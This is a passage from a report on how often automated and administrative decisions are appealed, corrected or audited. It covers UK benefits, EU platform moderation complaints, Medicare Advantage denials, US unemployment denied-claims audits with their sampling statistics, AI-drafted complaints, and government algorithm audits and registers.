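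A change in procedure shows how much reversal rates depend on new evidence. In 2019 the department began contacting claimants during reconsideration to collect further information. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23 per cent in January to 39 per cent in December. The original decisions are unlikely to have become that much worse in eleven months, so most of the rise probably came from the further information. By the same reasoning, an agency could lower its reversal rate by asking claimants fewer questions.

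The most automated part of PIP is missing from these figures. When a claimant doesn't return the application form in time, the department refuses the claim automatically. The series that follows decisions through to appeal starts with the assessment, so it omits these refusals. They appear in the general reconsideration figures, where a wave of disputes over unreturned forms caused a spike in the share of awards that changed in July 2021.

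Claimants appeal very few Universal Credit awards. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 46,000 new benefit appeals in April to June 2026, and a fifth of them, about 9,000, concerned Universal Credit. Millions of households received three monthly awards in that time, so claimants appealed well under one award in a thousand. Some of those appeals were about fitness for work, which people assess, so even fewer challenged automated decisions. The tribunal ruled in favour of 45 per cent of the Universal Credit claimants whose cases it heard.

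### Content moderation in the EU

Most of the laws described earlier give people individual rights only over significant decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act has no such limit for social media. A platform that removes or demotes a post, however trivial, must give the user its reasons and let them complain to the platform for free. If lack of notice and cost were the main obstacles to appealing, many users should complain.

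The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up what the largest platforms and online shops reported for the second half of 2025. They decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision in 39.1 per cent of them. Reversal rates ranged from 9.6 per cent at YouTube to 93.5 per cent at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the outcomes.

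Complaints are still uncommon as a share of decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares platforms' reports with the official database in which they must record each moderation decision. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative in that half-year, and according to its database entries, software alone handled 91 per cent of its decisions. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints, about six for every hundred actions it reported, or nine for every hundred if only the 169 million actions in the database are counted. The gap between report and database is much larger for other platforms. Snapchat reported 19.8 million actions on its own initiative but entered 0.7 million in the database.

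TikTok's own figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that its automated moderation has a precision of 97.6 per cent, meaning that 2.4 per cent of its interventions are mistaken, which would be 6.2 million mistakes over 259 million actions. Yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2 per cent of the complaints it decided, or about 7.1 million. The two counts don't cover exactly the same decisions, since users can also complain when TikTok rejects their reports of bad content. But unless nearly everyone with a good case complained, either the precision figure is too high or many reversals don't correct mistakes.

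A user who loses a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but hardly anyone does. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints decided. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. Some of those rulings may not reflect the merits of the original decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that this dispute body rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't send it the content, which happens often. When Appeals Centre Europe could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time.

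### Why people do not appeal

Some people never see the notice, including many of those Michigan accused of fraud. Others read it but can't tell what they would be arguing against. In a KFF survey, a quarter of insured American adults said they had difficulty understanding particular terms their insurer used. In Medicare Advantage, the doctor's office does much of the work of an appeal, so whether a patient appeals may depend on how busy its staff are.

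Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree with a decision or to supply evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. An appeal without room for evidence is quick to file, but it gives the reviewer little information that wasn't available for the first decision.

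The threshold worked out earlier implies that small sums should matter too, but the insurance data can't confirm it. Medicare Advantage insurers have reported appeals without specifying the type of care, so researchers can't check whether people accept denials of cheap items and appeal denials of expensive ones. A federal pilot began collecting figures by type of service in 2026, and the government expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

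Then there is the fear of losing more. A British reconsideration or tribunal hearing can lower an award as well as raise it. If q is the claimant's estimate of the chance of a cut and L the size of that cut, she appeals only if

p × S − q × L > C.

Suppose a disabled woman thinks an appeal would give her an even chance of gaining £30 a week and a one in ten chance of losing £75 a week. Over a year, her expected gain is £780 and her expected loss is £390, so the risk halves the financial value of appealing. Someone who depends on the existing payment for rent may give the risk far more weight.

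The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly make "manifestly unfounded" complaints. Maynard counts 1.5 million such suspensions by YouTube in half a year, compared with 7 million complaints that YouTube decided. YouTube has to protect its reviewers from abuse of the process, but the risk of suspension gives users a reason not to complain when they aren't sure their complaint is a good one.

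### Complaints drafted with AI

Chatbots can reduce the cost of appealing, C, by explaining a decision letter and drafting a reply. The earlier claimant would ignore any loss under £300. If a chatbot cut their cost of appealing from £150 to £30, that threshold would fall to £60. Many small errors that people now tolerate would then be worth appealing, provided people noticed them.

People use AI to write complaints. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) analysed 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that a detection method attributed 17.7 per cent of the bureau's complaints to AI by August 2024. The method also flagged 1.5 per cent of complaints from before ChatGPT's release, which must have been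 false alarms. It misses text that people have edited heavily, so the true share may be higher. But people who used AI might have complained without it.

Better evidence on numbers comes from American federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases filed between 2008 and 2025. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was almost flat and averaged 11.3 per cent. It then climbed by about three percentage points a year and averaged 16.9 per cent. Lawsuits by people without lawyers rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while those by people with lawyers fell slightly.

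The timing is consistent with AI being the cause but doesn't prove it. In the two types of case Cohen-Sasson studied closely, about 14 per cent of the later free-form complaints showed signs of AI drafting beyond the earlier baseline. Those complaints cited more law and came more often from first-time plaintiffs. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. But in Social Security cases, which are closest to the subject of this report, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points.

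If people file weaker appeals because appeals have become easier to draft, reversal rates will drop even when the original decisions are no better. An agency that judged itself by its reversal rate would then wrongly conclude that its decisions had improved.

AI may also help people find out where to complain. Complaints to the EU's own ombudsman rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025. The office attributes part of the rise to AI tools that suggest it to people with a problem (European Ombudsman, 2026). The number of inquiries it opened rose far less, from 415 to 492.

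Elsewhere, other causes of rising complaints are easy to find. Wood, in *AFCA complaints hit record high in 2025*, reports that the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) received 111,373 complaints in 2025, up 14 per cent. AFCA (2026) says that 2,162 concerned the collapse of two investment funds. Those would account for only about a sixth of the increase, and complaints rose across every type of financial product.

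Faster government processing, rather than AI, could explain much of the recent rise in British appeals over Personal Independence Payment (PIP). New benefit appeals in April to June 2026 were 55 per cent higher than a year earlier, and PIP appeals were 52 per cent higher. Claimants cannot appeal until the department has finished reconsidering their case, and in the quarter to April it cleared 42 per cent more PIP reconsiderations than a year before. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* reproduces a government answer linking the faster work to extra decision-making staff. If the usual share of claimants then appealed, PIP appeals would have risen by 42 per cent without any effect from AI, leaving only about 7 per cent more to explain. The department was also refusing more new claims. These changes do not explain why appeals over Disability Living Allowance nearly tripled.

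### Whether review bodies can keep up

The British benefit tribunal was falling behind, receiving 46,000 cases in one quarter and closing 31,000, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. The backlog stood at 129,000, though a recording problem may have inflated that by about 5,000. At that pace, the tribunal would need about a year to clear it even if nobody lodged another appeal. The average case took 37 weeks.

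Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes such as unfair dismissal, estimates that its workload has grown by 70 per cent in three years and blames AI for part of the increase. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026) reports 44,039 new cases in the ten months to April 2026, about 20 per cent above the previous year's pace. The commission is reviewing its procedures. British employment judges think AI is probably making claims more complex, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer quoted there, says tribunal delays long predate AI and come from years of underfunding.

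Long complaints can be as much of a burden as numerous ones. In The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, a South African financial ombudsman's office describes complaints of 150 or even 200 pages, some citing court cases that don't exist. Staff used to read a paragraph and decide whether to investigate. Companies now send AI-written replies too, but the office insists that people write its own. In Australia, Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system* reports similar trouble with irrelevant legal arguments.

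Reviewers could save time by analysing similar complaints together, but most appeal bodies still decide them one by one. If people had appealed half of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, insurers would have faced about two million appeals instead of 470,000. Longer queues can also deter people from appealing. A claimant owed £240 may decide the money isn't worth a nine-month wait, even if a chatbot writes the letter for her.

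## Random checks of all decisions, appealed or not

Appeal figures could show only that between 9 and 98 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, because nobody had re-examined the denials that patients accepted. A random-sample audit fills that gap because it is as likely to re-examine an uncontested refusal as one that was appealed. The American unemployment insurance system runs such audits of refused claims every week.

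### How the Denied Claims Accuracy programme works

States run unemployment insurance under federal supervision. The US Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B* describes how its Denied Claims Accuracy programme checks the claims they refuse. Each week, every state lists the refusals it issued from Sunday to Saturday in three separate lists, one for each type. Monetary refusals go to people who earned too little before they lost their jobs. Separation refusals are based on how the job ended, for example by resignation. Nonseparation refusals concern ongoing requirements, such as looking for work and reporting income.

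Software picks cases at regular intervals down each list, starting from a random number supplied by the Department of Labor. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) sets a minimum of 150 cases of each type per state per year, or about three a week from each list. States wait two weeks before drawing the earnings refusals, because wage records from another state or a federal employer may arrive late and show that the person is eligible.

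An investigator then reads the file and tries to contact the claimant, her employers and anyone else with relevant information, such as a doctor or a trade union. The investigation covers only the type of issue that led the state to refuse the claim. If the state decided that she wasn't available for work, the investigator checks her availability but not her earnings. The investigators work for the states whose decisions they audit, although the programme letter calls them independent and federal staff monitor their work.

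The department publishes two rates for each type of denial. The improper denial rate is the share of denials that investigators find wrong. The adjusted rate leaves out any that the agency had corrected, or the claimant had overturned on appeal, before the investigation ended. Comparing the two shows what share of wrongful denials the agency or an appeal had corrected by then, which appeal statistics can't show.

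### About one refusal in eight

In *Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, O'Rourke (2025) reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of refusals were wrong over ten years. The rate for earnings refusals has varied most: it was 17.68 per cent in 2020, 8.54 per cent in 2022 and 11.26 per cent in 2023. The 2023 figures cover July 2022 to June 2023. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management* page also lists a report for 2024.

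In the 2023 reporting year, investigators completed 22,914 cases, a sample representing 6.1 million refusals. Applying the error rate for each type of refusal to the number of refusals of that type gives about 743,000 wrongful denials, or 12 per cent. (A person can receive more than one refusal, so the number of people is smaller.) The adjusted rates give about 624,000, so agencies and appeals had corrected only about 16 per cent of the wrongful denials by the time the investigators finished.

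Some corrections will have come later, since states complete most investigations within 90 days and an appeal can take longer. But a wrongful refusal of unemployment benefit is among the most noticeable administrative errors, because the claimant has just lost her wages and is told by letter that she will get no benefit. If five in six of these errors are still uncorrected when an investigator arrives, an error that leaves someone £20 a month short seems unlikely to be corrected.

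The published rates don't separate decisions made by software from those made by staff. Earnings refusals are probably the closest to automated decisions in the sense used here, because they mostly depend on comparing wage records with a fixed minimum. Their causes also seem similar to those of the systematic errors described earlier.

One cause is the period over which states count wages, usually the first four of the last five completed quarters. If a woman starts work in October 2022 and loses her job in June 2023, the state counts only her wages from October to December 2022 and may refuse her, although she worked for almost nine months. Many states therefore have an alternative rule that counts wages from the last four completed quarters, which would add her wages from January to March. According to O'Rourke, 39 states had such a rule in 2023, but only 39 per cent of the people refused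 on earnings in those states received a determination under it.

O'Rourke reports that 97 per cent of California's earnings refusals contained an error of some kind, and nearly three-quarters of the errors involved the alternative period. Most of those claimants would have failed under the alternative rule too, so the refusal was right even though the state had skipped a step. Overall, 25.58 per cent of earnings refusals reached the wrong result.

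In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98 per cent of the errors in earnings refusals. A separate check of people whom Georgia paid found that their wage records were correct only half the time and too low in 32 per cent of cases, by $6,022 on average. O'Rourke rightly warns that the records of people who were refused may differ from those of people who were paid, but an employer that under-reports wages would affect both groups.

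About 35 per cent of Georgia's earnings refusals were wrong, compared with 2.3 per cent of its separation refusals and 0.7 per cent of its nonseparation refusals. Earnings refusals made up less than a tenth of the total, so the combined rate comes to 4.6 per cent, well below the national average. An official who saw only the combined rate would think Georgia was doing well. Georgia's adjusted and unadjusted rates were identical for all three types, meaning nobody had corrected any of the wrongful refusals in its sample before the audit.

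### Why volume hardly affects precision

California's investigators completed 134 earnings cases to represent 157,362 refusals, while Georgia's completed 146 to represent 14,267. The Department of Labor reports a smaller margin of error for California, 7.75 percentage points against Georgia's 8.57, even though California had a slightly smaller sample and eleven times as many refusals.

For a simple random sample, the usual approximation for a 95 per cent margin of error is

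margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) ],

where p is the share of sampled decisions that are wrong, n is the sample size and N is the number of decisions. Volume appears only in the last bracket. For California that bracket is 0.999, and for Georgia it is 0.990. Leaving it out altogether would change Georgia's margin by half of one per cent of its value, so the department ignores it.

This formula gives 7.4 points for California and 7.7 for Georgia. The published margins are a little wider because the department treats each week as a separate small sample and gives busy weeks more weight. Its estimate of the variance is

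(1/N²) × Σ N_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/(m_h − 1),

where N_h is the number of refusals in week h, m_h is the number of cases investigated that week, and p_h is the share of them that were wrong. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the result.

If California's software refused ten times as many people next year, a sample of 134 cases would measure the error rate about as well as before. But halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, so a state that wanted to know its rate to within four points instead of eight would need around 600 investigations of that type.

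The formula can also mislead when a sample is tiny. Delaware sampled 155 earnings refusals for the 2023 report but completed checks on only nine. Investigators found no errors in those nine, so the department's table gives Delaware an error rate of 0.00 per cent, plus or minus 0.00. The formula gives a margin of zero whenever p is zero, however few cases were checked. If 28 per cent of Delaware's refusals had been wrong, a sample of nine would still have contained no errors about one time in twenty.

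### Finding a rare fault

A good overall error rate can hide a bad rule, as Georgia's 4.6 per cent nearly did. The danger grows with the number of decision pathways. A benefit system might make 10 million decisions a year along 200 pathways. One pathway might handle 5,000 unusual cases, such as foster carers with seasonal jobs, and wrongly deny 20 per cent of them. Those 1,000 wrongful denials would be only one in every 10,000 of the system's decisions.

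An auditor who draws 6,000 decisions at random from the whole system has a

(1 − 0.0001)^6,000 ≈ 0.55

chance of drawing none of the 1,000. If she draws 30 cases from each pathway instead, also 6,000 in all, the chance of finding no error on the faulty one is 0.8^30, or about 0.1 per cent. At two hours a case, either audit takes 12,000 hours, which is 7.5 staff-years of 1,600 hours each.

| Sample | Cases expected from the faulty pathway | Chance of finding none of its errors | Chance of finding at least two | Staff-years |
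|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 from all decisions | 3 | 55% | 12% | 7.5 |
| 30 from each of 200 pathways | 30 | 0.1% | 99% | 7.5 |
| 67,000 from all decisions | About 33 | 0.1% | 99% | 84 |

An audit needs a good chance of finding two errors because a single wrong decision looks like an accident. Six wrong decisions out of 30 on the same pathway would make most auditors check the rules. A simple random sample would have to be eleven times larger to do as well.

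The work of sampling each pathway grows with the number of pathways, not the number of decisions. If the system doubled to 20 million decisions, the auditor would still need 7.5 staff-years. If its designers added 100 pathways, she would need 3.75 more. Two hours may be too little for a case in which somebody has to track down a former employer, but even at ten hours a case, auditing 10 million decisions would take fewer than 38 staff-years.

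Thirty cases aren't enough to catch every fault. If the pathway got only 2 per cent of its cases wrong, the auditor would miss the problem more than half the time. She also has to decide what counts as a pathway. A set of 20 yes-or-no rules can produce over a million combinations, and taking 30 cases from each would be impractical, so she would have to group similar ones together and accept that she might miss a fault within a group. A statistical model has no ready-made list of pathways. An auditor could group its decisions by score, type of household or source of data, but she would be guessing where the errors are.

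Checking the same number of cases from each pathway also makes the estimate of the overall error rate less certain. If half of all decisions follow one pathway, the 30 cases from that pathway determine half the estimate. An agency that wants both a reliable overall estimate and a good chance of finding rare faults has to pay for some equal samples and some samples proportional to each pathway's volume.

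### A second look at Medicare Advantage denials

The inspector general of the US health department faced this trade-off when reviewing Medicare Advantage. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) examined denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The inspectors drew 250 denials of prior authorisation at random and kept 247 after removing ineligible cases. They sampled a smaller share of denials from the insurers that had issued the most, to avoid sending them too many requests for files. As a result, 50 cases represented 5,177 denials by the two insurers with the most, while 120 cases represented 2,514 denials by the nine with the fewest.

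Specialists in medical billing compared each denial with Medicare's coverage rules. If the answer depended on medical need, a doctor read the records, and a panel of three doctors had to agree before the inspectors counted the care as necessary. The inspectors estimated that 13.3 per cent of the denials were for care that met the rules, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent. The estimate comes from a different year than the appeal figures and excludes the smaller insurers, but unless practice changed enormously by 2024, it rules out most of the range that those figures left open.

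Some of the errors involved very little money. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Its internal criteria treated canes and walkers as similar devices and allowed only one every five years. Medicare's rule on walkers has no such limit, and the doctors thought the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane. The same criterion could affect any other member whose cane was no longer enough, but few people would appeal over $112 if they could pay it themselves.

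The inspectors also reviewed 183 eligible cases in which an insurer refused to pay for care a patient had already received. They estimated that 18.1 per cent of these refusals were wrong. In one, a provider had claimed $108 for physical therapy. The insurer's system should have sent claims from providers with several tax numbers to a member of staff, but a programming mistake prevented this. Instead, the software picked the wrong tax number and treated the provider as outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspectors requested the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

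For both kinds of denial, the inspectors recorded how many errors insurers had reversed before being asked for the files, which happened about three months after the original decision. The table shows these results alongside those from unemployment insurance.

| Type of refusal | Cases reviewed | Wrong | Wrong and not yet corrected | Share of wrong refusals already corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
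| Unemployment benefit: earnings | 7,469 | 11.26% | 9.58% | 15% |
| Unemployment benefit: how the job ended | 7,719 | 11.05% | 9.36% | 15% |
| Unemployment benefit: continuing conditions | 7,726 | 12.94% | 10.79% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage: prior authorisation | 247 | 13.3% | 10.5% | 21% |
| Medicare Advantage: payment for care already given | 183 | 18.1% | 11.8% | 35% |

It makes sense that payment refusals were corrected most often, because hospitals and clinics have billing staff whose job is to chase them. But the Medicare samples are small, and the difference between 21 and 35 per cent could easily be chance. The low correction rate in every row is a more dependable result. Insurers had reversed every wrongful denial of prior authorisation in the sample that was appealed. The rest stayed in place largely because nobody had appealed.

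The insurers' trade group, AHIP, called the inspectors' account misleading. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports AHIP's argument that insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018 and that the inspectors objected to only 33 of the 247 denials. AHIP has a point about proportion. If insurers deny 5 per cent of requests and 13 per cent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about seven requests in every thousand. That is the right figure for judging how often the system obstructs care, but a patient deciding whether to believe a refusal letter needs the 13 per cent figure. At that error rate, the 4.1 million denials in 2024 would include more than half a million wrongful ones.

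The 33 denials may not all have been errors. Many came from insurers' own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan. The federal agency in charge of Medicare said insurers could add criteria that did not contradict its coverage rules, but its guidance was too vague for the inspectors to tell which ones it would allow. The inspectors' estimate is best read as the share of denials that traditional Medicare would probably have approved. The Medicare agency also checks samples of denials when it audits insurers, but it doesn't calculate what share were inappropriate, according to HHS OIG.

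The inspectors returned to the subject in June 2026 with a different method. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for a place in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Insurers denied 12 per cent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and insurers reversed 95 per cent of those they appealed. The contractor naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of its denials that were appealed.

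These figures also come from appeals, so they show only that about 17 per cent of the denials were overturned. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives a reason to doubt even the 95 per cent. An insurer's public quality rating suffers if it upholds a denial and the outside reviewer disagrees, so it may overturn denials it still thinks were correct.

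The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found much lower reversal rates, 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals. KFF puts the appeal rates for these two services at 31 and 36 per cent. Across the three services, appeals succeeded less often where they were more common, as in traditional Medicare.

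The inspectors recommended that the government regularly collect data on every request, by type of service and contractor. The data would help the government spot an outlier such as naviHealth, but would not show which denials were wrong. Re-examining 250 randomly chosen nursing facility denials would show what share were wrong, to within about six percentage points.

### Overpayments and wrongful denials

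In 2023, American states sampled 23,919 unemployment insurance payments and 23,991 denials to check for overpayments and wrongful denials. The two audits are similar in sample size but differ in almost every other respect.

An investigator auditing a payment checks everything that could affect the claimant's eligibility that week and calculates how much she was overpaid or underpaid. An investigator auditing a refusal checks one issue, collects at most a third as much information, and doesn't put a dollar value on the error. States must complete 95 per cent of payment audits within 90 days. The standard for refusals is 85 per cent, according to the Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates Report*.

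The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts overpayments in 2025 at $4.55 billion, or 12.65 per cent of spending, and underpayments at $179 million, or 0.5 per cent. These figures make the system appear to err in claimants' favour 25 times as much as against them. But the underpayment figure covers only people who received some benefit, so it leaves out those whom the state wrongly refused altogether.

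One estimate of what this leaves out comes from a 1998 pilot, which O'Rourke cites. It suggested that wrongful denials might cost workers more than 3 per cent of all regular state benefits paid. Three per cent of the $26.9 billion spent in 2023 is about $800 million, which is over five times the underpayments recorded that year but only about a fifth of the overpayments. If the 1998 ratio still holds, which is a big assumption after 25 years, counting wrongful denials would greatly increase the measured errors against claimants, but overpayments would still be larger in dollars.

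Overpayments are easier to price because the agency knows what it paid. To price a wrongful denial, investigators would have to estimate how long the person would have stayed out of work and claimed. That is a fair reason for the figure to be rough, but it doesn't really explain why there is no figure at all.

Federal law also requires programmes to report an improper payment rate below 10 per cent, and the Department of Labor holds states to the same limit, using audits of paid claims. The national rate for 2024 was 14.41 per cent, so many states are under pressure to lower theirs. A state could do this by refusing more doubtful claims, and any resulting wrongful denials would not count against the limit.

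The two errors did not simply trade off in the 2023 results. Overpayments made up 39 per cent of the money Florida paid out, and between 4 and 11 per cent of its refusals were wrong, depending on the type, as one would expect of a lenient state. But Massachusetts did badly on both, overpaying 23 per cent and getting about a quarter of its separation and nonseparation refusals wrong. Poor records or overstretched staff can produce errors in both directions, so reducing overpayments needn't mean turning away people who qualify.

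Reviews of food assistance in the United States are divided in a similar way. States review random samples of active cases, meaning households that already receive help, and review refusals and terminations separately. North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS, 2025) reproduces a federal table that ranks states by their error rates in active cases alone, with Alaska last. Wrongly turning a household away does not affect a state's rank.

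In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions bases its fraud and error statistics on random samples of benefit awards that it is currently paying. The samples capture underpayments, including ones that claimants would never report, such as that of the shop worker whose wages Universal Credit counted twice. But they miss people whose claims the department wrongly refused, because those people have no award to sample.

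### Where random checks fail

A sample can include only what is on the list it is drawn from. The American lists contain formal, documented refusals, so they exclude claims still waiting for an answer and claims that people withdrew, perhaps after a confusing form or a discouraging phone call. They also exclude people who never applied, some because an earlier wrongful denial had convinced them, or someone they knew, that there was no point. To find those people, an agency would need to start from a different list, such as tax records or a household survey.

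Reviewers can repeat the mistake they are supposed to find, as Australian staff did when they checked job seekers' cancelled benefits against a policy that had departed from the law. Incomplete records can have the same effect. When an employer wrongly classes a worker as an independent contractor, her pay never enters the state's wage records. An investigator who relies on those records will also conclude that she earned too little to qualify for benefits.

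The claimant is often the only person who could point this out, but in 2023 investigators had no interview or questionnaire from the claimant in 57 per cent of earnings refusals, 49 per cent of separation refusals and 43 per cent of nonseparation refusals. Some of these claimants had moved or gone back to work. The Department of Labor says its investigators can usually learn enough from records and employers, which is plausible for a dispute over a resignation but less so for missing wages.

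How investigators make contact also affects what they find. In a 1991 pilot, the department compared telephone audits of paid claims with audits in person. In three of the four states, the telephone audits found only 60 per cent as much overpayment, at about half the cost. In 2023 investigators met the claimant in person in fewer than one in 200 audits of refusals. If the pilot's result carries over to refusals, the published rates are too low. Similarly, the Medicare inspectors worked from files that the insurers supplied and couldn't check whether anything was missing.

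Agencies can also stop sampling when they are busy. The department suspended the programme for about three months in the spring of 2020, and O'Rourke notes that it reported no rates for refusals in 2021. That year spending on regular unemployment benefits reached $99 billion, more than three and a half times the 2019 figure. The lists also left out the temporary pandemic programmes. The check lapsed when agencies were making the most decisions and were under the most strain, though moving investigators to urgent claims may well have been the right choice.

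Finding an error in a sample corrects very little by itself. States correct the wrongful denials that investigators find, where the law still allows it, but the 2023 audits covered fewer than four in every thousand denials. Everyone else affected by the same mistake depends on class-wide correction.

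## Which systems attract audits, press coverage and new laws

The American audits of refused claims run every week, whether or not anyone has complained. Most automated systems probably have no routine check like this. Outsiders examine them only if an auditor, a reporter or a legislator picks them out.

### What national auditors examined

For *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office began by surveying agencies about how much automation they used. The thirteen agencies that answered had made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, and software made 121 million of them with no human involvement. None of the decisions used AI, and some of the automation dated from the 1970s.

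The auditors then examined parental benefit, individuals' annual income tax and learner's permits for new drivers in detail. They seem to have chosen these more for volume than for public prominence, since the three agencies responsible made 80 per cent of the automated decisions in the survey, and few newspapers would investigate learner's permits.

The auditors found that automation had given people faster answers without raising administrative costs, and that every case now went through the same automatic checks. But they criticised the agencies for doing little to monitor whether fully automated decisions were correct, even though they tested whether their IT systems worked properly. The agencies also did too little manual checking of cases with a high risk of fraud or error. If one in a thousand fully automated decisions was wrong, there would be 121,000 mistakes a year that the agencies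 weren't well placed to find. The agencies said that accurate decisions depended on translating legislation into code, which is the step that went wrong in Australia when "must" became "may".

The thirteen agencies had 112 automated processes between them. Of these, 66 belonged to agencies that the auditors surveyed but did not examine further.

The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined how seven agencies, including the tax and social insurance agencies from the earlier audit, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. It calls the state's efforts "essentially event-driven". The agencies were well prepared to handle complaints but seldom looked for discrimination that nobody had reported.

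The full Swedish text of Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) reports that Swedish Customs carried out nearly 100,000 physical checks in 2024 and received 12 complaints alleging discrimination because of ethnicity or age. Some agencies said they had seen no reason to investigate because they heard so little from the public. But a lack of complaints is a poor reason not to investigate, because people selected for a check by a risk profile can't see who was left alone, and so can't tell whether the agency discriminated against them.

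From 2022 to 2024, Sweden's Equality Ombudsman received 274 complaints of ethnic discrimination by 92 public authorities and opened investigations into 17. Most official decisions fall outside the discrimination law. None of the 17 concerned a decision that the law covers, and none led to criticism of the authority.

The social insurance and employment agencies check their risk profiles and statistical models for possible discrimination before using them. They have seldom followed up the results, though both plan to do more. Riksrevisionen did not review individual cases, so it doesn't know how much discrimination the agencies are missing. It cites research, partly funded by the police, on people suspected of drug offences. When the suspect's mother was born in Africa or south-west Asia, the authorities closed about 30 per cent of cases after finding no crime, compared with about 15 per cent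 when she was born in a Nordic country. Officers rather than software made those decisions, but no single complaint could have revealed the difference.

The Swedish government agreed that discrimination was likely to go undetected. Its formal reply in August, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (Regeringen, 2026), says it has told the Ombudsman to help agencies look for risks of discrimination, including those from AI and automated decisions. The Ombudsman must report back by March 2028.

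The Netherlands Court of Audit instead used a risk analysis to pick nine algorithms, each from a different organisation (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Only three met all the basic requirements, including one that matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The office that runs passport photo checks could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the photos correctly.

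The auditors had looked for risky systems, so the six failures out of nine don't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. The test also mostly covered management, such as whether an organisation knew which staff had access to the algorithm and its data (six did not). A well-managed system could in principle pass and still apply a wrong rule, like the one in the Australian software.

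Other official reviews follow earlier scandals more directly. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that inspectors examined the Dutch probation service's software for predicting reoffending as part of a wider study prompted by the childcare benefits affair and a similar scandal over student loans. The service uses the software in about 44,000 cases a year, and inspectors found it was wrong 20 per cent of the time. That would be about 8,800 cases a year, in reports that judges use for sentencing and early release. In Britain, the National Audit Office published its review of HMRC's child benefit checks after reporters and MPs had taken up the families' cases.

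### What the public registers list

A public register could help auditors and reporters find systems they have never heard of. Britain's register had 59 entries in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). A later count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 entries from 73 public bodies.

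Government departments met a target of publishing every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* notes that the target left out the departments' attached public bodies. Local councils are only encouraged to take part. A tool belongs on the register if it significantly influences decisions or deals with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets organisations withhold information that could harm law enforcement or help people game the system. That exemption is reasonable, but it could easily apply to fraud models, which are among the tools most likely to stop someone's benefits. With so many organisations outside the requirement, the register's 136 entries are a poor guide to how many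 tools British public bodies use.

The Dutch register is much larger. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries from 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026. Amsterdam had published 69 entries and Rotterdam 28. Deventer, a city of about 100,000 people, had joined but published nothing, while the much smaller municipality of Asten had published 13. Asten probably doesn't use more algorithms than Deventer, so the numbers must partly reflect how willing each council is to register its algorithms.

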